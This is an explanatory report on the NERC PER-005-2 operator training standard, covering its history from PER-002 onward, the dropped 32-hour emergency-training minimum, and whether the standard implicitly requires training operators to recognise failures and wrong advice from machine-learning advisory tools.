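# Operator training under NERC PER-005 and the arrival of machine-learning advisory tools

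## What PER-005-2 requires and whom it covers

PER-005-2 is a standard that requires North American grid companies to train the people who run the high-voltage grid in real time. These operators work in control centers, where they watch power flows and voltages and give the orders that keep supply equal to demand and equipment within its limits. Software has helped them for decades, and some newer programs use machine learning to make forecasts and recommendations from patterns in past data.

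Two questions about the standard are in dispute. The first is whether PER-005-2 obliges a company that gives its operators such a program to train them on how the program can fail. The second is whether simulator practice keeps operators able to do the work themselves as software takes over more of it. Although this one concerns human skill rather than the meaning of a rule, discussing either question requires knowing what the rule contains.

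### Who writes the standard and who enforces it

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a not-for-profit company, writes reliability standards for the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US agency that regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, decides whether they become binding. Congress set up this arrangement in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act, and FERC certified NERC for this role in 2006. FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or direct NERC to address a subject, but it does not draft the text.

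A NERC standard becomes enforceable in the United States only when FERC approves it. NERC's board adopted PER-005-2 in February 2014. FERC approved it that June in *Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014), finding it "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest", the statutory test. Companies then had two years to prepare, and the standard took effect on July 1, 2016. It is still the current version. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), presented in August for the Texas regional enforcement body, includes no successor in its list of standards with future effective dates.

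NERC and six Regional Entities handle day-to-day enforcement, and NERC delegates much of the auditing to the Regional Entities. They can also make spot checks, open investigations and act on complaints. Companies certify their own compliance and report their own lapses. They produce training records on request and must keep them for three years or the period since their last audit, whichever is longer. FERC said in a 2024 statement to the federal budget office that companies do not routinely send it these records. Federal law allows civil penalties of more than $1 million per violation per day.

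NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* is 16 pages long, and only its numbered requirements, R1 to R6, bind a company. Each requirement has a matching "measure" that describes the evidence an auditor will look for. Guidelines and rationales at the back explain the requirements without adding to them. A table grades violations by severity. Under R1, for example, a company that has no task list or delivers no training commits a severe violation, while one that skips its yearly review commits a moderate one. The table has no grade for a training program that has all its parts but omits an important subject. An auditor who objected to the omission would have to argue that the company's approach was not systematic or that its materials did not fit its tasks.

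Canada's provinces make their own decisions about NERC standards. British Columbia's edition of NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* has the same six requirements as the US text, word for word, but different dates (October 2016 for most requirements, October 2017 for R5) and a different enforcer, the British Columbia Utilities Commission. An argument about the wording of R1 to R6 therefore applies in both jurisdictions, although the two enforcers may interpret that wording differently.

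### The companies and people it covers

NERC classifies grid companies by function, and PER-005-2 applies to five functions. A Reliability Coordinator has the widest view of the five, monitoring a region that includes several companies' systems, and can order those companies to act when a problem threatens to spread. A Balancing Authority keeps generation equal to demand within its area. A Transmission Operator monitors flows over the transmission system and voltages at substations, according to NERC's plain-language glossary. A Transmission Owner owns lines and substations, and a Generator Operator runs power plants. One company can hold several of these roles. PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and the District of Columbia, is a Reliability Coordinator, a Balancing Authority and a Transmission Operator.

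PER-005-2 mainly covers System Operators, whom NERC defines as people in the control centers of Reliability Coordinators, Balancing Authorities and Transmission Operators who operate the grid, or direct its operation, in real time. A separate standard, PER-003-2, requires them to hold a NERC certificate, which shows general minimum competence in the job. PER-005-2 deals with the training that each company gives for its own part of the grid.

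The US numbers below come from FERC's 2024 statement, which drew them from NERC's compliance registry.

| Role | US registrations, April 2024 | Requirements that can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability Coordinator | 12 | R1, R3, R4, R5 |
| Balancing Authority | 98 | R1, R3, R4, R5 |
| Transmission Operator | 165 | R1, R3, R4, R5 |
| Transmission Owner | 324 | R2, R3, R4 |
| Generator Operator | 1,028 | R6 |

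These are registrations, so PJM appears three times. The last two rows also include entities that the standard doesn't cover, because it applies to Transmission Owners and Generator Operators only if they employ certain kinds of staff.

For a Transmission Owner, the standard covers staff who can act independently to operate its part of the high-voltage grid, or direct its operation, in real time. Where a regional body such as PJM is the Transmission Operator, the utilities that own the lines often keep local control centers, whose staff may control a good deal of equipment under the regional body's supervision. Crews who switch equipment in the field are exempt. For a Generator Operator, the standard covers dispatchers at a central desk who receive instructions from the grid companies and may work out specific orders for individual plants. It excludes plant operators and dispatchers who only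 pass instructions along.

PER-005-2 also excludes the staff who maintain the energy management system (EMS), the control room software that gathers grid measurements and tests what would happen if equipment failed, from its training requirements. FERC accepted that exclusion in 2014 based on the evidence then available and told NERC to reassess it if later events suggested that these staff should be covered.

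In its *Petition for Approval of Revised GO and GOP Definitions*, NERC proposed to widen the definition of Generator Operator to include companies that operate smaller solar, wind and battery plants with a combined capacity of at least 20 megavolt-amperes, connected at 60 kilovolts or more. FERC had already approved the matching change to the registration rules in June 2024. A small solar operator with no central dispatch desk would still have no obligations under R6.

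### The six requirements

R1, the main requirement, obliges every Reliability Coordinator, Balancing Authority and Transmission Operator to use a systematic approach to develop and implement a training program for its System Operators. R1 doesn't specify the tasks or subjects to cover. Each company must list its own real-time tasks that affect reliability, using a method it documents, and review the list every calendar year. It bases its training materials on the list, delivers the training, evaluates the whole program once a year and makes any changes the evaluation shows are necessary. For the auditor, it keeps the method, the list with the date of its last review, the materials, records of who took which course on which date, and proof of the yearly evaluation, such as trainee feedback or an internal audit.

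R2 places the same duties on Transmission Owners for their local control center staff. They must keep a task list and review it each year, develop training materials from the list, deliver the training, and evaluate it each year. They need the same evidence to show compliance.

Under R3, these four kinds of company must verify, at least once, that each person can perform every reliability-related task the company has assigned to them. When a company adds or modifies a task on its list, it has six months to verify everyone on that task. A supervisor's check sheet with a name, date and task counts as evidence, and so does a test result. NERC rates the risk of violating R3 as high and the risk of violating the other five requirements as medium.

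R4 requires emergency training with simulation technology, but it applies to only some of the four. A System Operating Limit (SOL) is a limit within which equipment or the system must run, such as the most power a line may carry. An Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit (IROL) is an SOL whose violation could set off cascading outages. R4 applies to companies that control facilities with an IROL, or that have protection systems or operating guides to deal with IROL violations. They must train their operators using a simulator or other technology that replicates how the grid behaves, and they must keep training records as evidence. A company that newly meets these conditions has 12 months to comply. R4 doesn't specify how many hours of training operators need or how often they need it. The previous version of the standard required 32 hours of emergency training a year, but NERC dropped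 that minimum in PER-005-2. An operator's simulator time now depends on the company's own analysis under R1 or R2.

R5 requires Reliability Coordinators, Balancing Authorities and Transmission Operators to train their Operations Support Personnel. These employees coordinate or assess equipment outages for the current or next day, or determine operating limits, in direct support of real-time operations. The training covers how their work affects the tasks on the operators' list. The company evaluates the training every calendar year and keeps records with names and dates. FERC agreed in 2014 that companies may use reasonable discretion in deciding which employees fit the definition.

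R6 sets similar requirements for the central dispatchers of Generator Operators, who must learn how their jobs affect the reliable operation of the grid in normal conditions and in emergencies. The company again evaluates the training each year and keeps records of who completed it and when. Plant operators fall under another standard, PER-006-1, which, unlike PER-005-2, prescribes a subject. They must learn the workings of the protection systems and automatic emergency schemes that affect their plant's output. NERC can evidently write a training rule around a particular kind of equipment.

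This leaves the companies a great deal of freedom, and the paperwork is moderate. FERC estimates that the yearly evaluation and update take 14 hours of an engineer's time and eight hours of clerical work per registration, not including the training itself.

### Training as a five-step cycle

Under NERC's guidelines, a training approach is systematic if it determines what skills and knowledge a task needs, what training will produce them, whether the learner can then perform the task acceptably, and whether the training works, with adjustments where it does not. NERC does not prescribe a method, but the guidelines refer companies to handbooks that the US Department of Energy issued in the 1990s and to a 1975 model from Florida State University, known to trainers as ADDIE (analysis, design, development, implementation and evaluation).

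One task from the guidelines illustrates the cycle. When power on the transmission system exceeds an SOL, the operator must apply the correct procedure and bring the loading back within normal limits. In a hypothetical case, a line with a normal limit of 500 megawatts carries 540 after a neighboring line has tripped.

In the analysis step, which comes first, the trainers establish that their operators perform this task in real time and that reliability depends on it, so they add it to the list. Then they identify what the task requires. An operator has to notice the overload, know how long the line can tolerate it, choose among remedies such as switching lines or raising output at one power plant and lowering it at another, and know whom to call. In the design step, the trainers turn these findings into a checkable objective, which is to bring loading back under 500 megawatts by the correct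 procedure within the time the line's emergency rating allows. They also decide how to teach it, perhaps with an hour on the procedure followed by a simulator exercise.

During development, somebody writes the lesson and builds the exercise, including the tripped line, the 540 megawatts and a sheet on which the instructor marks each action. During implementation, the operators on each shift take the course.

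During evaluation, trainers check whether each operator can now do the task and whether the course worked well. If half the operators relieved the overload but took too long to pick the right power plant, the trainers revise the course. They may also revisit the analysis, because an operator who hesitates over the choice of plant may lack knowledge that the analysis didn't list as part of the task.

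The parts of R1 follow this sequence closely. The task list belongs to analysis, the materials to design and development, the delivery to implementation and the yearly review to evaluation. The later steps build on the analysis, so if the trainers describe the overload task as a matter of meters, ratings and telephone calls, the lesson and the exercise will cover those. Software that operators consult during the task enters the training if the analysis mentions it or if a later evaluation finds a problem with it.

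### Advisory tools and the two ways they fail

An advisory tool is software that forecasts, ranks, explains or recommends while a person decides. For example, a program might give the operator with the overloaded line a list of five changes in power plant output, ranked from most to least effective, and the operator could pick one or ignore them all. In this report, the term means a tool built on machine learning unless the text states otherwise. A program that adjusts generators on its own, as many Balancing Authorities have had for decades, is not an advisory tool because no person decides on each adjustment. The contingency analysis in an ordinary EMS does advise, but it uses an engineering model of the grid, and engineers have long experience in tracing the causes of such a model's errors.

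An advisory tool can fail in two ways, and the difference matters for both disputes. It can stop working, as when the server crashes while the line is carrying 540 megawatts and the ranked list disappears from the screen. That is awkward, but the operator knows at once that he has no advice and must find the remedy himself.

The tool can also give wrong advice that looks normal. For example, a crew might take a large transformer out of service for the week when the tool's training data include hardly any hours with it out. The tool still lists five remedies in the usual layout, but power now takes different paths, and the plant at the top of the list pushes more power onto the overloaded line. The screen doesn't show the error. The operator will catch it only if he has some independent idea of where the power should go, or if he sees the loading climb after he has acted. Similarly, a tool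 that ranks tomorrow's dangers can leave out the worst one, in which case the operator has no wrong entry to notice.

Manual operation means performing a task without the advisory tool, using measurements, procedures and the operator's own judgment. The EMS and its displays are normally still available. The operator has to switch to manual operation as soon as the tool is lost, but when the tool gives wrong advice, he first has to recognize that it is wrong. An operator who could relieve an overload unaided may never use that skill if he accepts the tool's first recommendation.

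PER-005-2 does not contain the terms "advisory tool", "tool failure" or "manual operation". The only technology its requirements mention is the simulation technology in R4. Any requirements about other software must follow from the task lists companies write and from the word "systematic".

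## How the training rules changed from PER-002 to PER-005-2

PER-005-2 is the third mandatory standard on operator training since 2007. It replaced PER-005-1, which had replaced PER-002-0. With each revision, NERC extended the rules to more people and let companies decide more of the training content. FERC pushed for the wider coverage and mostly accepted the less detailed requirements.

| | PER-002-0 | PER-005-1 | PER-005-2 |
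|---|---|---|---|
| FERC approval | March 2007 | November 2010 | June 2014 |
| Staff covered | Real-time operators at Balancing Authorities and Transmission Operators | System Operators, including those at Reliability Coordinators | Also local control center staff, support staff and central generation dispatchers |
| Basis of the program | Criteria listed in the standard | Systematic approach to training | Systematic approach to training |
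| Emergency training per year | Five days | 32 hours | Each company decides |
| Simulation | "Realistic simulations" for everyone | Simulation technology, if the company has IROL duties | The same, extended to Transmission Owners |
| Instructors | Must know system operations and how to teach | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |

### PER-002-0 and what FERC found missing

The industry set up NERC after a 1965 blackout in the northeastern United States, and for four decades its operating policies were voluntary guidelines. In April 2005 NERC rewrote them as measurable standards, but companies still faced no mandatory penalties for breaking them, according to a statement FERC (2010) sent to the federal budget office. Congress changed that with a law passed later in 2005.

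By then, the blackout of August 14, 2003 had given the industry a new reason to worry about training. It began in Ohio and hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. A joint US-Canadian task force found that some Reliability Coordinators and Balancing Authorities had not trained their staff adequately to recognize and respond to emergencies, and it believed this contributed to their failure to declare an emergency while people could still intervene. According to FERC's *System Personnel Training Reliability Standards* (2010), the task force also urged NERC to require training for operators, their supervisors and IT staff in how to "recognize and respond to abnormal automation system activity". Neither PER-005-1 nor PER-005-2 has a separate requirement for this training.

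PER-002-0 mostly listed the features a training program had to have. The company needed a plan for initial and continuing training and had to set aside time for that training. Its instructors had to be competent in both running the system and teaching. Operators had to receive at least five days of emergency training a year, using realistic simulations. Reliability Coordinators came under another standard, PER-004-1, which had the same five-day rule and required their operators to have a "comprehensive understanding" of their area.

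A company could have met most of this list without examining what its operators did on shift. FERC made PER-002-0 mandatory in Order No. 693, issued in March 2007, but told NERC to improve it. FERC wanted the standard to identify what training should achieve for each job, and to require companies to fit their programs to the job and the person and develop new programs systematically. It also wanted the standard to cover Reliability Coordinators, local control centers, central generation dispatchers and some support staff. Companies that controlled a significant portion of load and generation would have to train on simulators, although FERC let this requirement depend on a company's role and size because of the cost. NERC also had to find out whether it could develop "performance metrics" to measure whether the training worked.

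These directives were in tension, because a systematic approach uses the company's own analysis to determine what training people get and how they get it, while a simulator mandate fixes part of the method in advance. FERC evidently thought one standard could contain both, and PER-005-1 did.

### PER-005-1 and the duties it no longer spelled out

NERC filed PER-005-1 in September 2009. FERC approved it in Order No. 742, published in November 2010 (Federal Register, 2010). R1 was largely the same as it is today, and R2 required verification of operators' abilities. R3 set a minimum of 32 hours of emergency training every 12 months and required some companies to use simulation technology. Twenty-eight parties filed comments, and none opposed approval.

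Commenters disagreed about the requirements NERC had taken out. PER-005-1 no longer mentioned continuing training, instructor competence or a Reliability Coordinator's knowledge of its area. FERC asked whether companies would still have to provide for these things. NERC and most commenters replied that continuing training is part of any systematic approach, so R1 implicitly required it. Two utility companies, MidAmerican and NV Energy, thought an auditor could not enforce a duty that wasn't in the text. MidAmerican, the transmission company ITC and the regional grid operator SPP made the same objection about knowledge of the area.

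FERC sided with the majority in Order No. 742 and held that all three duties remained enforceable. It found that any systematic approach "would entail continual training to refresh system operators' knowledge" and to cover new tasks. FERC was less comfortable about the instructor requirement, and agreed that NERC should follow through on its offer to reconsider whether a later version should state it explicitly. The later version, PER-005-2, doesn't mention instructors.

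These findings matter to the dispute over advisory tools because FERC read specific duties into a general phrase. That reasoning may not extend to new duties, because all three had appeared in earlier standards and FERC was deciding whether NERC had preserved them. Nobody asked FERC in 2010 whether the phrase could also create a duty that no earlier standard contained.

FERC also read R1 as requiring companies to consider each operator's individual needs when they develop training. Wisconsin Electric objected that FERC was adding unstated conditions, such as an assessment of operators' medical condition, and that these would become a compliance checklist outside the standard. Baltimore Gas and Electric wanted FERC to be stricter and make the Department of Energy's training handbook mandatory for the whole industry. FERC refused to impose the handbook but called it "a particularly good and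 relevant model". It kept its position on individual needs, explaining that a training plan should close the gap between the skills a task requires and the operator's competence at it.

The simulator requirement, R3, called for technology that replicates how the grid behaves, and FERC asked whether this meant a model of each company's own system. NERC and everyone else who commented said it did not. The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association argued that the important lessons are common to all systems, such as how generators respond to a change in frequency or how picking up too much load during a restoration can make them trip. Portland General Electric estimated that a simulator of its own system could cost several hundred thousand dollars up front, plus engineers to maintain it.

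Only the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells and transmits power in the Pacific Northwest and already used custom simulators, wanted to make them mandatory. To spread the cost, it proposed one detailed simulator of the whole interconnection that companies could use remotely. ITC conceded that a custom model would prepare operators better for emergencies but doubted that the benefit would justify the cost for small companies. In Order No. 742, FERC accepted the industry's reading but said it still saw value in custom simulators. NERC offered to consider them in a later version. PER-005-2 has nearly the same wording on simulation as PER-005-1, so companies may still train on a generic model.

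FERC made the least progress on performance metrics. NERC pointed to each company's yearly evaluation and argued that measuring how operators perform in real emergencies would be of little use because emergencies are rare. NorthWestern, a utility, suggested alternatives, including testing operators on a standard set of simulated problems. Most commenters thought metrics were either infeasible or unnecessary. FERC concluded that they might be impracticable for PER-005-1 and encouraged NERC to finish a general project on measuring the effect of its standards. The industry therefore had no common way to compare the performance of operators trained under different rules, and both sides of the later argument about training hours had little evidence.

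### What counted toward the 32 hours

The 32-hour minimum came from the five days of training in PER-002-0 and PER-004-1. If a training day lasts eight hours, five days is 40 hours, so the new minimum was one day shorter. FERC did not discuss the difference in Order No. 742 or explain why 32 was the right number.

FERC also did not list the activities that would count toward the 32 hours. It described the 32 hours as a duty toward every System Operator, and the use of simulation technology in emergency training as a further duty, R3.1, for companies with the IROL responsibilities that now trigger R4. FERC mentioned no minimum number of simulator hours for those companies, and other companies could provide the 32 hours without a simulator.

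The effective dates in Order No. 742 support this reading. The 32-hour minimum took effect for everyone on April 1, 2011. The simulation duty in R3.1 did not take effect until April 1, 2014, to give companies time to buy the technology and build it into their programs.

On the same day in 2011, the old requirement for five days of training with "realistic simulations" expired. That phrase probably never meant a simulator in the technical sense, because if it had, FERC would have had little reason to ask for simulators in 2007. A tabletop drill in which an instructor announced which lines had tripped might have satisfied it. Still, PER-002-0 required every company it covered to train with some imitation of an emergency. PER-005-1 dropped that requirement for companies without IROL duties, and PER-005-2 has not restored it.

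### Wider coverage in PER-005-2

Since 2007, FERC had wanted the standard to cover local control center staff. NERC had argued that the Transmission Operator was already responsible for ensuring the work was done properly, whoever did it. FERC rejected this in Order No. 742 because PER-005-1 required a company to train only its own operators. PJM and its counterparts in New England and New York, which together served a peak load of more than 200 gigawatts, relied on utilities such as PECO and Consolidated Edison to carry out their instructions. The rule did not cover the utilities' operators. FERC called this a "reliability gap" and ordered NERC to close it.

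An informal group of industry specialists, with staff from NERC and FERC, began work on PER-005-2 in February 2013, mainly to address FERC's outstanding directives. The draft extended the training requirements to local operators, support staff and central dispatchers, but not to the people who maintain the energy management system.

NERC became more prescriptive in one respect. It extended the simulation requirement to Transmission Owners with IROL duties, although FERC's original directive on simulators had covered only Reliability Coordinators, Balancing Authorities and Transmission Operators. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs federal dams and power plants in the West, objected that simulators would cost a lot and add little, because local operators lack a wide view of the grid and receive instructions in an emergency. In its *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*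 (2014), NERC partly conceded the point. It acknowledged that a Transmission Owner would rarely control a facility with an IROL, but said that some might have protection systems to deal with IROL violations. FERC had said in 2010 that it expected the rules for local staff to stay close to PER-005-1.

### Why NERC dropped the minimum

The informal group proposed removing the 32-hour minimum, which FERC had not directed NERC to do. NERC's *PER-005 Standards White Paper* (2013) briefly gives the reasons. The group thought a systematic approach inherently leaves training hours to each company. It considered the minimum redundant under the criteria NERC was using to remove unnecessary requirements. It also objected that the minimum was not based on results and was "unnecessarily prescriptive".

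NERC gave FERC a fuller argument in its March 2014 petition. Many of System Operators' real-time tasks involve emergencies, so a company that follows R1 must list those tasks and work out how much emergency training they require and how often. NERC argued that R1 therefore already leads each company to the right number of hours. It said a uniform figure ignores the differences between companies and the risks they pose to the grid, and called it "unnecessary and inconsistent" with the systematic approach that FERC had approved.

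NERC added that companies would still have to repeat emergency training, citing FERC's finding in Order No. 742 that continual training is part of any systematic approach. FERC had relied on that finding to resolve its concern about text missing from PER-005-1, and NERC now used it to support removing more text.

NERC's objections that the 32-hour minimum is redundant and that it is inconsistent with a company's own training analysis are hard to reconcile. Suppose one company's analysis calls for 40 hours of emergency training and another's calls for 12. The minimum is redundant for the first company, but it does no harm and doesn't contradict the analysis. For the second company, it overrides the analysis and adds 20 hours of training, so it isn't redundant. NERC's real objection must be to the second case, where the question is whether to trust the company's figure of 12.

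In 2010 the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, urged FERC to let NERC gather experience with PER-005-1 and watch for gaps, but NERC had little such experience when it decided that companies could set their own training hours. R1 of PER-005-1 became enforceable on April 1, 2013, and the white paper proposing to rely on R1 alone is dated that July. The simulation requirement was not yet in force.

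The industry approved the draft with 74.63 percent in favor. Members voted on the standard as a whole, so the result doesn't show how many supported removing the minimum.

In its 2014 order, FERC approved the standard without the 32-hour minimum but did not rule on NERC's argument that a minimum is incompatible with a systematic approach to training. The order reports NERC's reasoning in one paragraph, and FERC's own findings concern the standard's wider coverage, the time allowed for compliance and the treatment of support staff. FERC received two sets of comments, one from a group of regional grid operators that supported the standard and one from PJM, which found it still too prescriptive and preferred accreditation of training programs. According to FERC's summary, neither defended the 32-hour minimum.

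### The case for keeping a floor

The best defense of the 32-hour minimum came earlier, in comments on a draft of PER-005-2. Ameren, a utility in Missouri and Illinois, reminded the drafters that the requirement went back to PER-002-0 and existed partly because of the 2003 blackout. It also pointed out that the rest of the standard requires companies to verify an operator's ability only once unless the task changes. Ameren asked what would still require emergency training every year if the minimum were removed, apart from the separate rules on restoring the system after a blackout and on losing a control center.

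NERC answered correctly that R1 requires continual training, so a company that trained its operators for emergencies once and never again would be in breach. But R1 doesn't specify how often the training must happen. A company could decide on four hours every other year, document the analysis behind the decision and present it to an auditor. Under PER-005-1, the auditor only had to add up the hours in the attendance records. Now the auditor has to show that the analysis was faulty, which takes expertise and can lead to disputes. The minimum number of hours also took little time to document. FERC estimated in 2010 that a newly covered company would spend 20 hours on the records for it.

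In discussing performance metrics, NERC had told FERC that real emergencies are too infrequent to provide a useful measure of training. This is another argument for a floor, because if that is right, emergencies are also too infrequent to show a company that it has cut its emergency training too far. The yearly evaluation is supposed to catch that mistake, but a year without emergencies looks the same whether or not the operators are well prepared. Companies can address this by testing operators on simulated emergencies, as NorthWestern suggested, but PER-005-2 doesn't require them to do so as part of the evaluation.

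However, hours only measure attendance. An operator can sit through 32 hours of lectures on procedures he already knows and be no better at his job. The figure also was not visibly based on any study of how quickly operators lose their skills, and it applied equally to the staff of a small utility and those of a Reliability Coordinator responsible for several states. The money the small utility spent on reaching 32 hours might have done more good elsewhere in its training program.

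These objections count against the 32-hour figure and against relying on an hour count alone, but they don't establish that a minimum is inconsistent with a systematic approach. A company can analyze its needs, find that they exceed the minimum and train accordingly. PER-005-1 combined a minimum with a systematic approach, and FERC approved both in the same order. PER-005-2 itself contains requirements that don't come from any company's analysis, including the yearly review of the task list, the six-month deadline for verifying new tasks and the simulation requirement in R4. NERC had reasonable grounds for thinking that 32 hours was wrong for some companies, but its claim that a minimum conflicts with a systematic approach was weaker. Without the minimum, an operator's yearly practice depends on the quality of an analysis that few people outside the company will examine.

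However, restoring the old 32-hour minimum would not settle the dispute about manual skill. The minimum guaranteed time for emergency training but did not specify which tools operators could use, so a crew could have spent all 32 hours following an advisory tool's recommendations.

### Hours and rules that remain

NERC still sets hour requirements in its certification program, which is separate from PER-005-2. It has long required operators to earn continuing education hours over a three-year cycle to keep their certificates, with some of those hours in simulations. Operators are responsible for meeting this requirement themselves, whereas the 32-hour rule required the company to provide emergency training to every System Operator, and the company could face a penalty if it didn't.

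The 32-hour rule ended when PER-005-2 replaced PER-005-1 in 2016. A company may keep 32 hours as its own policy, and its analysis under R1 may well support that figure. But a course advertised as meeting NERC's 32-hour requirement refers to a standard no longer in force.

PER-005-2 has now been in effect longer than either of its predecessors, and no successor has a scheduled effective date. Its requirements still do not cover custom simulators or instructor competence, the two subjects that NERC offered in 2010 to revisit in a later version.

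## The case that the standard already requires training on tool failures

Any duty to train operators on how advisory tools fail has to come from the general wording of PER-005-2. The case for such a duty is that a company cannot carry out R1 properly and still leave the subject out. It has five steps:

1. R1 obliges a company to work out what skills and knowledge its System Operators need for each task on its list.
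2. If operators perform a listed task with an advisory tool, using the tool is part of that task.
3. An operator who uses the tool has to recognize its bad advice and be able to manage without it, so the task requires these abilities.
4. The company must base its training materials on the task list and deliver the training, so the training has to cover these abilities.
5. The company must identify needed changes every year and implement them, so a tool that arrives after the course was written must find its way into the course.

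If all five steps hold, the company must train its operators both for loss of the tool and for wrong advice that looks normal.

This argument is reconstructed from the text of the standard. NERC has argued publicly for the duties to analyze tasks, build training on the analysis and correct it each year, but its petition for PER-005-2 does not apply those duties to advisory tools. The argument's two steps about tools are inferences.

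### The duty to analyze each task

The duty to analyze a task has to come from the phrase "systematic approach" in R1, because R1 does not contain the words "skills" or "knowledge". NERC explains the phrase in the Guidelines and Technical Basis at the back of the standard. It expects any systematic approach to determine four things, the first of which is the skills and knowledge that operators need for the listed tasks.

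The guidelines are not binding, but NERC took the same position before FERC in its 2014 petition. It wrote that R1 "obligates" companies to analyze what their operators need to perform the tasks competently. It also said it had reworded the rule on materials so that companies would base them on their own tasks "rather than some generic training materials". If the rest of the argument holds, a general course on machine learning would not be enough for operators who use a particular program to relieve overloads.

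In arguing against the 32-hour minimum in the same petition, NERC inferred that R1 requires emergency training, which R1 does not name. NERC wrote that because many listed tasks involve emergencies, such training "must be an integral part of any training program" under R1. The argument about advisory tools has the same form, so anyone who accepts NERC's inference about emergencies can't reject the one about tools merely because R1 doesn't mention them.

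Relieving an overload in an emergency, however, is itself a task that belongs on the company's list, while an advisory tool is a means of performing such a task. NERC's reasoning doesn't settle whether a task includes the tools used to perform it.

### Tools in the Department of Energy handbooks

NERC refers companies to three federal handbooks for help with the analysis. The first is the U.S. Department of Energy's *Training Program Handbook* (1994), written for its nuclear facilities. It does not legally bind grid companies. When the Department reaffirmed it in June 2014, it changed several instances of "must" to "should" and added that the handbook "contains no requirements". Still, the handbook is good evidence of what trainers mean by a systematic approach.

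The method that the U.S. Department of Energy (1994) describes covers tools at several points. To check a task list, trainers send experienced workers a questionnaire that includes the tools, equipment and references for the work. To analyze a single task, they record its starting conditions, the standard of performance, the critical steps, and the skills and knowledge those steps require. The sample form also has a space for tools and equipment.

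The trainers then write learning objectives, which should each state the conditions under which the trainee performs. These can include the tools, the state of the equipment, and abnormal or emergency situations. Ideally, conditions in training and testing are identical to those on the job. A control room that followed this advice would list its advisory tool on the form and leave the tool running for at least part of the test.

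That doesn't yet mean anybody has to consider whether the tool is wrong. Most of the handbook's sample objectives assume that the tools work. In one, a mechanic gets a misadjusted carburetor and the necessary tools and has to make the engine idle smoothly.

A few examples do cover instruments that might give misleading readings. In a sample test for radiation survey technicians, checking the portable monitor before use is a critical step, and a technician who gets it wrong fails the whole test. The handbook also offers fill-in-the-blank objectives that trainers can adapt to any system. These include recognizing the failure modes of chemistry monitors and identifying the conditions that verify an alarm.

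This is the handbook's closest example to an advisory tool that gives wrong advice, but the two differ. A monitor shows the present state of something, which a technician can often measure another way, while a ranked list of remedies predicts what will happen if the operator acts, and he has no measurement to compare it with until he has acted. A check at the start of the shift would find that the tool was down, but it would probably miss a tool that goes wrong only when a certain transformer is out of service. The fill-in-the-blank objectives are also optional, so they show that failure modes are a normal subject for a systematic program, not that every program must cover them.

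The second handbook on NERC's list, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Alternative Systematic Approaches to Training* (1995), gives the argument mixed support. It defines task analysis as finding the skills, knowledge or abilities required for "successful task performance", and it calls for companies to keep their training in line with current conditions. But it endorses a graded approach, in which the effort depends on the risk, so a tool that operators use only for minor tasks might need little attention.

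It also allows a quick "table-top" analysis, in which a facilitator questions as few as one worker and one supervisor. The result depends on what those two people know. If the tool has been in the control room for three months and neither of them has seen it give bad advice, the analysis is unlikely to include its failure modes, even though the company has followed a recognized method.

### Whether the task requires operators to catch bad advice

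NERC's guidelines also say that a company should define acceptable performance in measurable or observable terms, by asking how quickly, accurately or well the operator must do the task, or what response the customer must get. In the example of an overload, the test is whether loading returns within normal limits. For a tag, the electronic record of a scheduled power transfer, it is a yes-or-no check of whether the tag carries all the transmission rights it needs.

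These standards describe results. An operator who follows the tool's top recommendation and pushes more power onto the overloaded line has not met the standard, and neither has one who notices the error too late. If the tool is sometimes wrong, operators who can't tell when will sometimes fail at the task, so a sound task analysis would list recognizing the tool's errors among the required skills.

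A company could answer that its operators already have this ability. The Department of Energy advises trainers not to spend time on what trainees have mastered, and an operator who knows how power flows through his system may spot a bad recommendation without a course on the tool. That is plausible when the recommendation is visibly odd, but less plausible when the tool leaves the worst danger off its list.

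The company could also argue that it should fix or replace a bad tool instead of training operators to handle its failures. The 1994 handbook supports this argument too, because it says trainers should consider whether faulty equipment or inadequate procedures are causing poor performance before they write a new course. But the company can only fix faults it has found, and operators have to work with the tool in the meantime.

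Loss of the tool is easier to bring under R1, because nobody has to argue about whether operators should notice it and NERC already knew of similar trouble with older software. Its 2014 petition reports a review of 208 grid events and says human error or lack of training contributed to 10 of them. Six of the 10 involved the loss of EMS applications or of the related system that gathers measurements and sends commands, and the reviewers attributed two of those six to a lack of training. NERC cited these figures as a reason not to require training for EMS support staff. The figures concern software that stopped working, so they don't show how often software kept running but gave wrong results.

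### What the yearly evaluation adds

The yearly evaluation is the only part of R1 that explicitly requires a company to change its training. A company that fails to implement the changes it has identified commits a moderate violation under NERC's penalty table, the same grade as skipping the evaluation.

Suppose an instructor reports that three of eight operators followed a wrong recommendation during a simulator exercise, and the company's evaluation concludes that the course should cover wrong recommendations. The company must then act on that conclusion, and an auditor could check for the change by comparing the evaluation with the next year's materials. The duty to train on wrong advice is here about as firm as any in PER-005-2, and it doesn't depend on any theory of what belongs to a task.

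The difficulty is getting the problem into the evaluation. The Department of Energy's method has trainers review equipment changes for their effect on training, ask supervisors whether they expect new equipment that will require training, and consider whether incidents elsewhere in the industry could happen at their own facility. Any of these checks could reveal the problem, but R1 requires none of them by name. The evaluation can rest on trainee feedback, and trainees who have never seen the tool fail are unlikely to complain that the course omits such failures. The wording even gives a cautious company some reason not to write a problem down, because the company must implement only the changes it has identified.

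The standard also allows long delays. A company that evaluates its program in January of one year and December of the next has met the yearly requirement. A tool that went into service in February of the first year could run for 22 months before the company had to consider it in an evaluation. R1 sets no deadline for making the changes an evaluation identifies.

### The weakest step

The argument depends most on the claim that using a tool is part of the task. A company that rejects this claim can accept the rest of the argument and still leave the tool out of its task list, analysis and course.

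The text gives this claim little direct support. R1 refers to tasks and lets each company describe its own. The 1995 handbook defines a task as a unit of work with an identifiable beginning and end, a definition that does not mention the means of doing the work. NERC's overload example names the violation, the procedure and the result but does not mention the EMS, although an operator would hardly attempt the task without one. The 1994 handbook mostly lists tools among the conditions of a task, as things the worker has when he begins. A company could follow that pattern and write, "Given a ranked list of remedies, bring the line back within its limit." The analysis would then include the tool, but as something the operator could take for granted.

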